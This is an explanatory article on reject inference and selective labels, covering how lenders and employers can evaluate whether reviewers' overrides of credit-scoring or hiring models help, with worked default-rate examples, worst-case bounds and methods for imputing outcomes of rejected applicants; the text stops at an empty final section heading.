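# Reject inference and selective labels: how to tell whether human overrides of screening models help

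## Which outcomes a screening decision leaves unseen

Many lenders and employers use a screening model, a score or test that ranks applicants and recommends accepting or rejecting each one. A reviewer, such as a loan officer, recruiter or hiring manager, then makes the final decision. A decision that goes against the recommendation is an override. Organisations want to know whether overrides help, but they see outcomes only for the applicants their reviewers accept. A rejected borrower has no loan to repay or default on, and a rejected candidate never does the job. Computer scientists call records with outcomes missing in this way selective labels. In credit scoring, reject inference means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid.

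### Score, cut-off and reviewer

Lending has the more settled vocabulary because US bank supervisors wrote it down for their examiners. A credit scorecard awards points for items such as payment record, current debts and time with the present employer, and adds them up. The lender then picks a cut-off. *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) 2007 manual on credit cards, defines the cut-off as the score at or above which a bank grants credit and below which it refuses. The lender sets it as a business choice, since a lower cut-off brings in more customers and more bad loans.

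Banks differ in how much of the decision they leave to a person, according to the April 2021 edition of the credit card lending handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Most large retail lenders automatically approve applicants with high scores, reject those with low scores, and send borderline applications to an underwriter (a "gray zone" strategy). At small banks with few applications, underwriters tend to treat the score as one input among many.

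A lenient override accepts an applicant whom the model would reject, and a harsh override rejects one whom the model would accept. FDIC (2007) calls these low-side and high-side overrides in the underwriting chapter of its manual, but the plainer names fit hiring as well as lending.

The FDIC also sorts overrides by motive. An informational override draws on something the bank has learned that the score leaves out. A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for some type of application, and an intuitional override rests on somebody's judgment. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) used nearly the same list, giving large deposits at the bank as an example of extra information and describing intuition as "gut feeling."

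A gray zone makes overrides hard to count. The 1997 bulletin described banks that sent applications scoring between 190 and 210 to an analyst but counted only denials above 210 and approvals below 190 as overrides, so their figures left out the analyst's decisions. The OCC objected and recommended measuring overrides from the upper score. It withdrew the bulletin in April 2026, when it issued *Model Risk Management*, but override rates are still hard to compare across lenders because the counts may omit the applications on which people exercise the most judgment.

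An employer's process has the same parts. Applicants take a test or software scores their résumés, the employer sets a passing mark or ranks the pool, and a hiring manager chooses. The outcome of interest is usually how long the new employee stays or how well they do the work. Candidates can also turn down an offer, which leaves their outcomes unseen too. Lending has the same gap, and the FDIC lists a "booking rate" beside the approval rate because some approved applicants decline the credit.

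### The four cells

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan and the model would accept 700 of them. The reviewer rejects 60 of those 700 and accepts 60 of the other 300. Everyone the reviewer accepts takes the loan. The model's recommendation and the reviewer's decision together divide the applicants into four groups.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model would accept (700) | Both accept: 640 applicants, 32 defaults (5%) | Harsh overrides: 60 applicants, outcomes unseen |
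| Model would reject (300) | Lenient overrides: 60 applicants, 9 defaults (15%) | Both reject: 240 applicants, outcomes unseen |

The lender eventually learns how 700 loans turned out, 41 of them badly, but it never learns anything about the other 300 applicants. Even the outcomes it does see can take time to emerge. The OCC remarked in 1997 that a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months.

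If the lender had followed the model, it would also have made 700 loans. The same 640 people would have received loans, but the other 60 loans would have gone to the applicants in the harsh overrides instead of those in the lenient ones. Judging the reviewer on defaults therefore means comparing the 9 defaults among the lenient overrides with the number that would have occurred among the harsh ones, which is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 60.

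The override statistics that supervisors define measure how often reviewers disagree with the model. They don't measure this number or show who was right. By the FDIC's formulas, the override rate in the example is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. The high-side rate is 60 out of the 700 applicants above the cut-off (8.6%), and the low-side rate is 60 out of the 300 below it (20%). A bank can calculate all three on the day it decides, before anyone has made or missed a payment.

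Supervisors also look at loan performance where data exist. The OCC's 2021 handbook recommends comparing the bad-loan rate of low-side overrides with that of the lowest score band above the cut-off. It has no matching test for high-side overrides, because a bank has no loan outcomes for applicants it denied. In the handbook's sample tracking table, the band from 625 to 649 has 60 approvals, 350 denials and a bad-loan rate of 8%, which describes only the 60 approved loans. Below a score of 600, there are 2 approvals, 50 denials and a bad-loan rate of 100%. Both approved loans went bad, but the rate could be misread as covering all 52 applicants. A bank can record who made each denial and the stated reason, which helps it spot inconsistency but doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

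### Notation

Let X be the features in an applicant's file that the model can use, and let D be the reviewer's decision, with D = 1 for acceptance and D = 0 for rejection. Y\* is the potential outcome, meaning what the applicant would do if accepted, whether or not they were accepted. In the loan example, Y\* = 1 is a default and Y\* = 0 is repayment. Y is the outcome in the lender's records, which equals Y\* when D = 1 and is blank when D = 0.

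Some papers write the last definition as a product. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), for instance, uses Y = ZY\*, where Z indicates selection and corresponds to D. This formula is convenient, but if defaults are coded as 1, a rejected applicant gets the same zero as a borrower who repaid in full, so the data must include the decision as well as the outcome.

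*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist for everybody but stay hidden for some from labels that come into being only through acceptance. Medical testing involves the first kind, since a patient either has the disease or doesn't, whether or not they are tested. Loans and jobs involve the second. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) draws a similar contrast with financial trading, where anyone can look up the next day's price of an asset that a trading system declined to buy. There is no comparable record for a rejected job candidate. In lending and hiring, Y\* therefore describes what would happen if this applicant received this loan on these terms, or took this job under this manager, and it may change if the interest rate does.

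The overall default rate that the lender would see if it accepted everyone splits into two parts:

P(Y\* = 1) = P(Y\* = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(Y\* = 1 | D = 0) × P(D = 0)

In the running example, the acceptance rate P(D = 1) is 0.7 and the default rate among the accepted is 41/700, so the right-hand side is 0.041 + 0.3 × P(Y\* = 1 | D = 0). The records supply everything except that last probability. To judge overrides, an analyst needs the default rate among just the 60 rejected applicants whom the model would have accepted.

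The missing outcomes also affect the screening model itself if the lender builds it from past loans. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that training on observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1) and leaves P(Y | X) unknown. The lender's model therefore estimates outcomes for applicants with certain features whom a loan officer was willing to accept, but the lender applies it to all applicants.

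### Why the outcomes are missing

What an analyst can infer about the 300 rejected applicants depends on how they were selected for rejection. Statisticians use a classification that goes back to Roderick Little and Donald Rubin. Crook and Banasik's *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* applies it to credit.

Outcomes are missing completely at random when the decision has nothing to do with the applicant. For example, a lender with money for 700 loans might draw 700 names by lottery from its 1,000 applicants. D is then independent of both X and Y\*, and the 300 applicants not drawn would have defaulted at about the same rate as the 700 who were. Screening decisions are meant to depend on the applicant, and they do in the running example, where the reviewer accepted 91% of the applicants whom the model would accept and 20% of the rest.

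Outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features when the decision may depend on X but is unrelated to Y\* among applicants with the same X. In symbols, P(Y\* = 1 | X, D = 0) = P(Y\* = 1 | X, D = 1). (Statisticians shorten this to "missing at random", which is confusing because the decision may be highly systematic.) Suppose a bank tells its underwriters to decline anyone with less than a year in their current job once the month's lending limit is close. Job tenure and the date of application are both on file. An applicant with eight months' tenure who applied on the 3rd got a loan, and a similar one who applied on the 28th did not. The early applicants' repayments are a fair guide to how the late ones would have repaid, provided that people who apply late in the month are otherwise no different.

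That equation is only useful where both kinds of applicant exist. If every underwriter declines everyone with a recent bankruptcy, there are no accepted applicants with one to learn from, and a model's prediction for them is extrapolation. De-Arteaga and colleagues regard this as normal in selectively labelled data, because cases that all reviewers agree to reject never acquire a label. Their example is bail in New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A lender that always follows its cut-off has the same problem. Its decisions depend only on recorded features, but it has no loans below the cut-off.

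Finally, outcomes may be missing because of information the reviewer had but did not record. For example, a loan officer learns in conversation that an applicant's employer is about to close, declines the loan, and writes down only "declined". Another applicant with an identical file but a safe job gets the loan. D then depends on Y\* even among people with the same X, so the outcomes are missing not at random, and the accepted applicant's repayments are a poor guide to what the rejected applicant would have done. Information that the reviewer has and the model lacks, like the news about the employer, is called private information.

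Outcomes can be missing not at random even when no one overrules the scorecard, as in a criticism by the statisticians David Hand and William Henley that Crook and Banasik describe. An old scorecard might have used time at the present address, which the analyst building its replacement no longer has. If that item predicts default, the old rejections carry information about repayment that the new file lacks, so the outcomes are missing not at random for the new model. Whether outcomes are missing at random therefore depends as much on the analyst's data as on the lender's behavior.

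The distinction matters for overrides because assuming that outcomes are missing at random given X rules out in advance any benefit from the reviewer's private information. Under that assumption, among applicants with identical files, those the reviewer rejected would have repaid just as well as those the reviewer accepted, so anything the reviewer acted on beyond the file was irrelevant to repayment. The reviewer might still beat the model by weighing the recorded features better, but the case for human review usually rests on private information.

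The supervisors' list of motives suggests when the assumption is plausible. Policy overrides can satisfy it if the policy depends on something in the file. The assumption is doubtful for informational overrides almost by definition, and the FDIC observes that high-side overrides generally happen when derogatory information comes to light. Intuitional overrides may or may not satisfy it, because a hunch may reflect a real sign of trouble or just a reaction to somebody's accent.

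It is impossible to tell from the lender's records alone which case applies, because any test would need the missing outcomes. A further assumption is needed. One option is to assume that some recorded feature is a "shadow variable", meaning that it predicts repayment but played no part in the decision once repayment and the other features are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in a published credit-scoring study and in a second, much larger application, and found no usable one in either. He argues that this was bound to happen, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any feature that predicts it, and a feature the lender uses can't be a shadow variable.

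### Where the two names come from

The term "reject inference" was in common use in credit scoring by the early 1990s. Later authors keep returning to Hand and Henley's *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), which defined it as the process of inferring the status of rejected applicants and reviewed the existing methods. Joanes's *Reject inference applied to logistic regression for credit scoring* (1993) appeared in the same journal issue, and Crook and Banasik date one of the techniques to 1979. The purpose was to build a better scorecard, and the unknown status of rejected applicants was an obstacle to that.

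The term "selective labels" comes from a separate debate over whether machines decide better than people. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) used it for data in which the human decisions under study determine which outcomes are observed. Its leading example was bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. The paper also proposed contraction, which compares judges with a model and relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Medical researchers had encountered a closely related problem decades earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces "verification bias", the distortion that arises when only some patients receive a definitive test, to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

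## What it takes for an override to count as helpful

In the running example, a ban on overrides would have replaced the 60 lenient overrides, 9 of which defaulted, with loans to the 60 people in the harsh overrides. Overriding therefore reduced defaults if more than 9 of those people would have defaulted. The lenient overrides had a default rate of 15%, against 5% for the loans that the reviewer and the model agreed on, but this difference doesn't show that overriding triples the risk of default or ought to stop.

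The 640 agreed loans are a poor benchmark because the lender would have made them under either policy. They also come from the safer part of the pool. If the model works at all, applicants below the cut-off are riskier on average, so even a very good reviewer's lenient overrides will probably default more often than other loans. The OCC's recommended comparison, with the lowest score band above the cut-off, is fairer, but it still leaves out the applicants in that band whom the reviewer turned down.

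Employers can make the same mistake. People a manager hires against a test's advice may leave sooner than their colleagues but still stay longer than the rejected candidates would have.

### Comparing at the same acceptance rate

The example is simple because the reviewer and the model both accept 700 people. Suppose a more cautious colleague approves only the 500 with the best scores from the same 1,000 applications. Her default rate will almost certainly be lower than the model's, because she has rejected the riskiest 200 of the people it would accept. She has overruled the model 200 times but kept its ranking of applicants by risk, so the lender could get the same result by raising the cut-off.

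Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, remove this effect in a study of bail judges. For each judge, they move the algorithm's cut-off until it would release the same share of defendants as the judge does, and then compare the two misconduct rates (misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again). In lending, let A = 1 if the model would accept an applicant at the cut-off that matches the reviewer's acceptance rate. The quantity to estimate is then

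Δ = P(Y\* = 1 | D = 1) − P(Y\* = 1 | A = 1)

Δ is the reviewer's default rate minus the model's at the same acceptance rate. A negative Δ means the reviewer did better. For the cautious colleague, Δ is zero, since a model with a higher cut-off would pick the same 500 people.

The formula simplifies because the applicants whom both accept appear in both terms and cancel. The acceptance rates are equal, so there are as many lenient overrides as harsh ones, and

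Δ = w × (ℓ − h)

where w is the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are lenient overrides, ℓ is the default rate among the lenient overrides, and h is the rate at which the harsh overrides would have defaulted. In the example w is 60/700 and ℓ is 15%, so the reviewer beats the model if h is above 15%. (With groups of 60, a small difference between ℓ and h could easily be luck.)

Matching the acceptance rates can change which decisions count as overrides. The cautious colleague made 200 harsh overrides by the lender's own cut-off but none by the matched one. A lender therefore can't take the overrides for this calculation straight from its override log unless the reviewer accepts as many people as the model would.

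Fixing the rate separates skill from leniency, assuming reviewers accept applicants in order of perceived risk. A reviewer's order can differ from the model's because she weighs the items in the file differently or because she has private information. Angelova and colleagues point out that either could help or hurt. Many bail algorithms are deliberately crude, so a judge may be able to read the same file better. A judge's private information may be a real warning sign or something irrelevant, such as whether the local football team won that week. Δ measures the net effect of these differences but doesn't separate their sources.

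Δ also doesn't show whether the reviewer's acceptance rate is a good one, or how she would do at another rate. She might be better than the model at picking the safest half of the pool but worse at picking the safest nine-tenths. Because she normally sees the model's score before she decides, Δ compares a person using the model with the model alone.

### The bias from using accepted applicants only

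A lender can calculate the first term of Δ from its records, but not the second, which includes applicants refused by harsh overrides, whose repayment was never observed. Using only the applicants who cleared the cut-off and did get loans leaves that group out. The default rate among those borrowers is 32 out of 640, or 5%, while the reviewer's overall rate is 41 out of 700, or 5.9%. By this comparison, overriding raised the default rate by 0.9 percentage points.

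Angelova and colleagues show what is wrong with the shortcut by adding and subtracting the model's true rate:

P(Y\* = 1 | D = 1) − P(Y\* = 1 | A = 1, D = 1) = Δ + [P(Y\* = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y\* = 1 | A = 1, D = 1)]

The term in brackets is the selection bias, which is the gap between the default rate of everyone the model would accept and the default rate of those the reviewer also accepted. The table gives its size in the running example, in defaults per 700 loans, for different numbers of applicants rejected by harsh overrides who would have defaulted.

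| Harsh overrides that would have defaulted | Model's defaults | Reviewer minus model (true difference) | Selection bias | Accepted-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | +9 | −3 | +6 |
| 3 | 35 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| 9 | 41 | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| 20 | 52 | −11 | +17 | +6 |
| 60 | 92 | −51 | +57 | +6 |

The shortcut gives the same result in every row because it doesn't use the harsh overrides. A reviewer who prevented a net 11 defaults would appear to have caused 6.

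The shortcut is right only in the second row, where the harsh overrides would have defaulted at 5%, the same rate as the applicants the reviewer let through. Using it therefore means assuming that the reviewer can't spot bad risks among people with good scores. The better a reviewer is at harsh overrides, the more the bias counts against her.

### Costs, other goals and loan terms

At a fixed acceptance rate, default rates alone determine whether a reviewer earns more than the model, even though a default usually costs a lender much more than a repaid loan earns. Suppose that each repaid loan earns g, each default loses c, and H of the 60 harsh overrides would have defaulted. The reviewer's profit minus the model's is then (g + c) × (H − 9). The values of g and c affect only the size of the gain or loss.

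That result depends on g and c being the same for everyone. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lets the payoffs vary with the applicant's features, since the profit on a repaid loan may depend on its size. If the 9 defaults among the lenient overrides were on loans of $30,000, and 20 people in the harsh overrides would have defaulted on loans of $3,000, the reviewer lowered the default rate but exposed the lender to $270,000 of bad debt instead of $60,000.

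Costs also matter again when acceptance rates differ. To decide whether the cautious colleague was right to approve only 500 people, the lender has to weigh the defaults she avoided against the interest lost on loans she turned down that would have been repaid.

The records are enough to judge whether the 60 lenient overrides were better than making no loans at all. Of those loans, 51 were repaid and 9 defaulted, so together they were worth making if a default costs less than about 5.7 times what a repaid loan earns. This doesn't show whether the reviewer chose better than the model, because the loans could have been worth making or not in either case.

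A harder problem is that reviewers may have goals that the recorded outcome doesn't capture, which economists call omitted payoffs. A loan officer might approve a weak application to keep a valuable business client. A hiring manager might choose somebody who will probably leave within two years but do excellent work until then, which would count as a mistake in a comparison based on length of service. Angelova and colleagues chose a setting where this problem is relatively small, since the law in their city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Even there, a judge might care more about new crimes than about missed court dates, or might go easier on some kinds of defendant. Angelova and colleagues note that such a judge would still fall short of her legal mandate, though not necessarily because she predicts badly. They contrast bail with sentencing and college admissions,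 where decision-makers may legitimately pursue several goals at once. Most lending and hiring resembles admissions more than bail, so a positive Δ there is weaker evidence that the reviewer made mistakes.

The potential outcome Y\* refers to a loan on particular terms, but reviewers who make lenient overrides can often influence those terms. Suppose the reviewer in the example halved the loan amount for each of her 60 lenient overrides, and that 25% of those borrowers would have defaulted on the full amount. She then gets credit for picking good risks when she actually made the loans safer. That may be a good reason to keep her, but the lender could get the same benefit by having the model offer smaller loans to people just below the cut-off. Bail raises a similar problem because judges can attach conditions to release, such as reporting to an officer or paying a deposit, that may affect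 whether the defendant turns up.

### Bounds without assumptions

An analyst can calculate the extremes without knowing how the 60 harsh overrides would have turned out. If none of those applicants would have defaulted, the model's default rate would have been 32 out of 700, or 4.6%. If all of them would have defaulted, the rate would have been 92 out of 700, or 13.1%. The reviewer's rate of 5.9% lies between the two, so overriding may have raised the default rate by up to 1.3 percentage points or lowered it by up to 7.3. Economists call these worst-case bounds, and much of the theory goes back to work by Charles Manski in the late 1980s.

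The range always includes zero. Since h can be anything from 0 to 1, Δ can be anything from w × (ℓ − 1), which is never positive, to w × ℓ, which is never negative. Without an assumption about the rejected applicants, then, a lender can't tell from its own records whether its reviewer did better or worse than the model at the same acceptance rate, however many loans it has made. There are trivial exceptions. For example, if no lenient override defaulted, the reviewer can't have done worse than the model. When Angelova and colleagues applied worst-case bounds to their bail judges, the share who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

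The bounds can still be useful because their width, w, limits how much overriding could have changed the default rate. If lenient overrides make up only 1% of a reviewer's acceptances, overriding can't have moved the rate by more than one percentage point. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) derives bounds on the difference in error rates between people and an AI system acting alone, and these also tend to be narrow when the people mostly agree with the system.

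Analysts can also make bounds needlessly wide by calculating them separately for the reviewer and the model. Suppose the lender counts as errors both accepted applicants who default and rejected applicants who would have repaid. The reviewer made between 41 and 341 errors, depending on how the 300 people she rejected would have turned out, and the model would have made between 83 and 383. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the reviewer made anywhere from 342 fewer errors than the model to 258 more. But the 240 people whom both rejected add the same number of errors to each side, so they cancel. The difference is then 18 − 2H, where H is the number of defaulters among the 60 people only the reviewer rejected. It runs from 102 fewer errors to 18 more, a range that still includes zero but is a fifth as wide. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*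 (2024) develops this idea into a general method for comparing two decision policies.

Real lenders often reject far more people than the lender in the example. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assembled the 2012 records of LendingClub, a US online lender. They contain 337,277 rejected applications and 53,367 loans with a known result, of which 8,644 (16.2%) defaulted. The default rate among all 390,644 applicants could be anywhere from 2.2%, if no rejected applicant would have defaulted, to 88.6%, if every one of them would have.

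LendingClub required a minimum score of 660 on the FICO scale, the most common US credit score. Of the applications, 180,903 fell below that minimum and another 23,097 had no standardized score. LendingClub issued no loans in either group, so the data contain no direct evidence about how such applicants repay. Restricting the calculation to the 186,644 applications at or above 660 narrows the range only to between 4.6% and 76%.

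Even the recorded features of issued loans and rejected applications don't match up well. Mansouri notes that the amount on file for an issued loan may already reflect a cut by the credit department, while a rejected application shows the amount the person asked for. These data also can't show whether overrides helped, because they don't record which decisions went against a model's recommendation.

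### Narrowing the bounds

Rambachan and colleagues set out a general way to replace the extreme assumptions that every rejected applicant would have defaulted, or that none would, with more plausible ones. The analyst limits how far the default rate of rejected applicants may differ from that of accepted applicants with the same recorded features. A limit of zero amounts to assuming that outcomes are missing at random given the features, and no limit gives the worst-case bounds. In between, the analyst could assume that rejected applicants would default at least as often as similar accepted ones, but at no more than some multiple of their rate.

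In the running example, suppose that accepted applicants with files like those of the harsh overrides default at 5%. The reviewer breaks even if the rejected applicants would have defaulted at three times that rate, which is 9 of the 60. If the multiple is between one and two, between 3 and 6 would have defaulted, and overriding did harm. If it could be as high as four, the range is 3 to 12, and overriding could have helped or harmed. The break-even multiple is more useful than a single estimate because a manager who knows the business can ask whether people whom reviewers turn down are really three times as risky as their files suggest. The multiple also depends on the starting rate. Harsh overrides may cluster just above the cut-off, and if similar accepted applicants default at 10%, the reviewer breaks even at a multiple of only 1.5.

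Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which became loans. They built one credit score from funded loans alone and another that allowed unfunded applicants to be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank had funded only the third of applications with the lowest predicted risk, switching scores would have changed the decision for 10.1% of applicants. Among funded loans, a score of the first kind made larger errors for people with below-average incomes. This gap could disappear across all applicants only if unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features.

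The limit can also come from data instead of judgment. Some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, and whether they default on, say, a credit card can stand in for the missing outcome. Rambachan and colleagues formalize this by assuming that the substitute matches the true outcome as often among rejected applicants as among accepted ones. Suppose that 20 of the 60 people in the harsh overrides later default on a credit card, and that card defaults match loan defaults for 90% of accepted borrowers with similar files. The substitute is then wrong for 6 of the 60, so between 14 and 26 of them would have defaulted on the loan. Even the low end is more than 9, so the lender could conclude that the reviewer helped. But the assumption may not hold, because someone who has just failed to get a loan may fall behind on a card as a result. Limits can also come from differences between reviewers who receive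 similar applicants.

In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri limits the odds of default instead of the rate, and compares three credit models by their average error on the 5% of cases each predicted worst. On LendingClub's issued loans, a model trained to give extra weight to defaults did best, at 0.661 against roughly 0.8 for the other two. On estimates for all applicants, which assume no hidden difference between rejected and accepted people with the same features, the same model did worst, at 0.813. These estimates rely heavily on extrapolation to scores below 660, so the new ranking is also uncertain. But they show how a lender could choose the wrong screening model by testing only on people it had already approved.

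A second exercise in the same paper tests a limit that is too tight. Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes in a set of 53,367 loans with known results, so that the odds of default were three times as high among the hidden loans as among similar visible ones. Repeating this 20 times gave 120 comparisons between pairs of models. Assuming these odds were equal produced a verdict in all 120 comparisons, but 16 were wrong. Allowing for the true factor of three produced no wrong verdicts but left 83 comparisons undecided. Collecting more of the same data doesn't remove this trade-off. In simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 records to 100,000 reduced the average width of the bounds from 0.61 to 0.15, but the 0.095 due to hidden outcomes did not shrink.

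Two rules can sometimes be ranked without any limit on what the missing outcomes could be. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* tests whether any other rule using the same features would be more accurate than an existing one for both of two groups of people, without widening the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. It fills in every missing outcome in the existing rule's favor. If a rival rule still does better, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes were. Suppose the existing rule would reject 100 people whom the rival would accept, but underwriters gave loans to 80 of them anyway, and 70 repaid. Even if the other 20 would all have defaulted, the existing rule is wrong about 70 of the 100.

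This works because people had already made loans to most of the applicants on whom the two rules disagree. Applicants rejected through a reviewer's harsh overrides never got loans, so we don't know whether they would have repaid. The method also requires some known repayments and some known defaults for nearly every combination of features, so it can't be used for LendingClub applicants with credit scores below 660.

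### Testing a reviewer for mistakes

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) deals with missing outcomes and omitted payoffs together by examining whether any combination of goals and private information could make a decision-maker's choices sensible. If none could, the decision-maker must be misjudging how the recorded features relate to risk.

Rambachan proves that analysts can't detect such mistakes without two assumptions. They have to specify which features the reviewer might care about for reasons other than predicting default, and at least one feature must matter only for prediction. They also need an informative upper limit on how often rejected applicants would have defaulted.

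Suppose the test compares applicants from the same town who want the same size of loan, because the reviewer may favor certain towns or loan sizes. Suppose also that she cares about payment records only as a guide to default. She accepts some people with poor records, and 20% of them default. She rejects some people with clean records, and the analyst can show that at most 10% of them would have defaulted. She could then have reduced defaults by accepting more people with clean records and fewer with poor ones, whatever she had learned in conversation. Without that upper limit, the analyst would have to allow that everyone she rejected might have defaulted, and she could always say that she knew something about them.

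Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges who decided on pretrial release between 2008 and 2013, using the quasi-random assignment of cases to limit what the missing outcomes could be. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants would fail to appear in court. The other judges may also have made such mistakes, since the test shows only that their choices are consistent with some set of goals and some private information.

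A judge who fails the test may still be worth keeping for some decisions. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. In the October 2022 draft of the paper, handing only those decisions to an algorithm did at least as well as the judges under every weighting of missed court dates against detention that Rambachan tried. Handing over all the decisions did worse than the judges under some weightings, by as much as 25%. This could be because judges who misread the extreme cases knew something useful about the rest, but the 25% is a worst-case estimate across the possible values of the missing outcomes, so it doesn't prove that they did.

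## Filling in outcomes for rejected loan applicants

Worst-case bounds give a lender a range, but to build a scorecard for all applicants, the lender needs data that represent all of them. So credit scorers fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, or give some accepted applicants extra weight to stand in for rejected ones. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), a survey of statistical software, describes this as typically the final stage of building a scorecard but calls its practical benefits questionable. *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) points out that most of the methods are empirical, so their assumptions often go unstated.

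The same name can also refer to different methods. Crook and Banasik use "augmentation" to mean reweighting accepted applicants, but in MathWorks' software guide *Use Reject Inference Techniques with Credit Scorecards*, it means adding rejected applicants to the data with predicted outcomes.

### Predicting from accepted applicants

In extrapolation, the analyst fits a model to accepted applicants only, then uses it to predict how likely each rejected applicant was to default, given the features in the file. To build a new scorecard, the analyst turns these predictions into outcomes, adds the rejected applicants to the data and fits the model again.

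This assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, which rules out useful private information. Even when the assumption holds, the lender may have made no loans to people with similar files, and the prediction then depends on the type of model. A logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, extends the trend it found among accepted applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that models built from decision trees can't do this because they only divide up the range of values in the accepted data.

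In hard-cutoff augmentation, the analyst scores the rejected applicants, picks a threshold, and records everyone on the risky side as a defaulter and everyone else as a repayer. MathWorks sets the threshold so that 75% of rejected applicants count as defaulters, which it describes as the industry's general assumption but also as subjective. The method also discards the uncertainty in each prediction. If 100 rejected applicants each have a 30% chance of defaulting, about 30 would default, but a hard cutoff records either none or all 100 as defaulters.

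Fuzzy augmentation avoids this problem by entering each rejected applicant twice. Someone with a predicted default probability of 30% goes into the data as a defaulter with a weight of 0.3 and as a repayer with a weight of 0.7. But this adds no information about how features relate to default. Let p(x; β) be the predicted default probability for an applicant with features x when the model's coefficients are β. Fitting a logistic regression to the accepted applicants means finding the coefficients for which

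Σ (yᵢ − p(xᵢ; β)) xᵢ = 0

where yᵢ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Call the solution b. A rejected applicant's two entries together add this to the left-hand side:

p(x; b) (1 − p(x; β)) x − (1 − p(x; b)) p(x; β) x = (p(x; b) − p(x; β)) x

The added term is zero when β = b, so the original coefficients still solve the equation and the scorecard stays the same, although it can change a little if the analyst also uses the enlarged data to recode the features. Crook and Banasik make a similar point about extrapolation. If the accepted applicants' coefficients also hold for rejected applicants, adding predicted outcomes should barely change the estimates but will make them look more precise than they are.

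### Assuming that rejected applicants are riskier

Parcelling can treat rejected applicants as worse risks than accepted ones with the same score. The analyst sorts the rejected applicants into score bands, estimates each band's default rate from the accepted applicants' data, and multiplies it by a chosen factor. If the estimated rate in a band is 10% and the factor is 2, the analyst picks 20% of the band's rejected applicants at random and records them as defaulters.

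Parcelling can therefore account for private information if the analyst chooses the right factor, but the lender's records can't show which factor is right. Bücker shows that without a shadow variable, the remaining equations have a curve of solutions, each with a different strength of connection between default and the decision. A single factor also treats everyone in a band alike, whether the reviewer rejected them after an alarming phone call or because the lender had nearly reached its monthly lending limit.

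### Labelling in rounds

Iterative reclassification, which Joanes applied to credit scoring in 1993, repeats the labelling step. The analyst labels the rejected applicants with the accepted-only model, fits a new model to everyone, relabels the rejected applicants with it, and continues until the labels stop changing. The method makes the same assumption as extrapolation, but mistakes can build up over the rounds. Hard labels make the link between features and default look cleaner than it is, and the next model learns this exaggerated link and produces labels that match it. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) compared methods on data that included LendingClub loans and Santander credit cards, and reclassification consistently did worst.

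Self-learning is more selective about which rejected applicants it labels. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version, in which the analyst fits a model to accepted applicants, labels only the rejected applicants with the most confident predictions, adds them to the training data, then refits the model and repeats the process. The method assumes that accepted and rejected applicants come from the same population, but screening is meant to separate them. Early labeling mistakes also spread, because every later model trains on them.

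Kozodoi and colleagues adapt the method to lending in three ways. They first drop the rejected applicants who look least like accepted ones, since predictions for them are unreliable, and those who look most like accepted ones, since they add little. They label rejected applicants with a simple logistic regression and use a more powerful model for the final scorecard. They can also add more defaulters than repayers, because rejected applicants are probably riskier as a group. The analyst chooses the ratio, much like the factor in parcelling. In *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) similarly use an outlier test to avoid labelling rejected applicants who are too unlike the accepted ones.

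### Reweighting by the chance of acceptance

Reweighting uses only real outcomes. The analyst first uses data on all applicants to estimate each one's probability of acceptance, then weights each accepted applicant by one divided by that probability. If a lender accepted 20 of the 100 applicants in a score band, each of the 20 counts five times, once for themselves and four times for people the lender rejected. The analyst then fits a model of loan default to the weighted loans.

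This assumes that accepted and rejected applicants in the same band default at the same rate, so, like extrapolation, it leaves no room for useful private information. It also needs some accepted applicants in every band. Banasik and Crook note in *Lean Models and Reject Inference* that reweighting is impossible if a lender applies a known scorecard without overrides. The lender then accepts everybody above the cut-off and rejects everybody below it, so there are no accepted applicants to represent those below.

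Lenient overrides can fill this gap, but the applicants accepted this way are a poor sample of everyone the model would reject. In the running example, the reviewer accepted 60 of the 300 applicants whom the model would reject, and 9 of them defaulted. If the analyst reweights by the model's recommendation alone, each of the 60 counts five times, and the method estimates that 45 of the 300 would have defaulted. If the reviewer picked the 60 safest applicants, the true number is higher, and the better she is at identifying safe applicants, the more the method underestimates the risk of those she rejected.

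### The 60 harsh overrides

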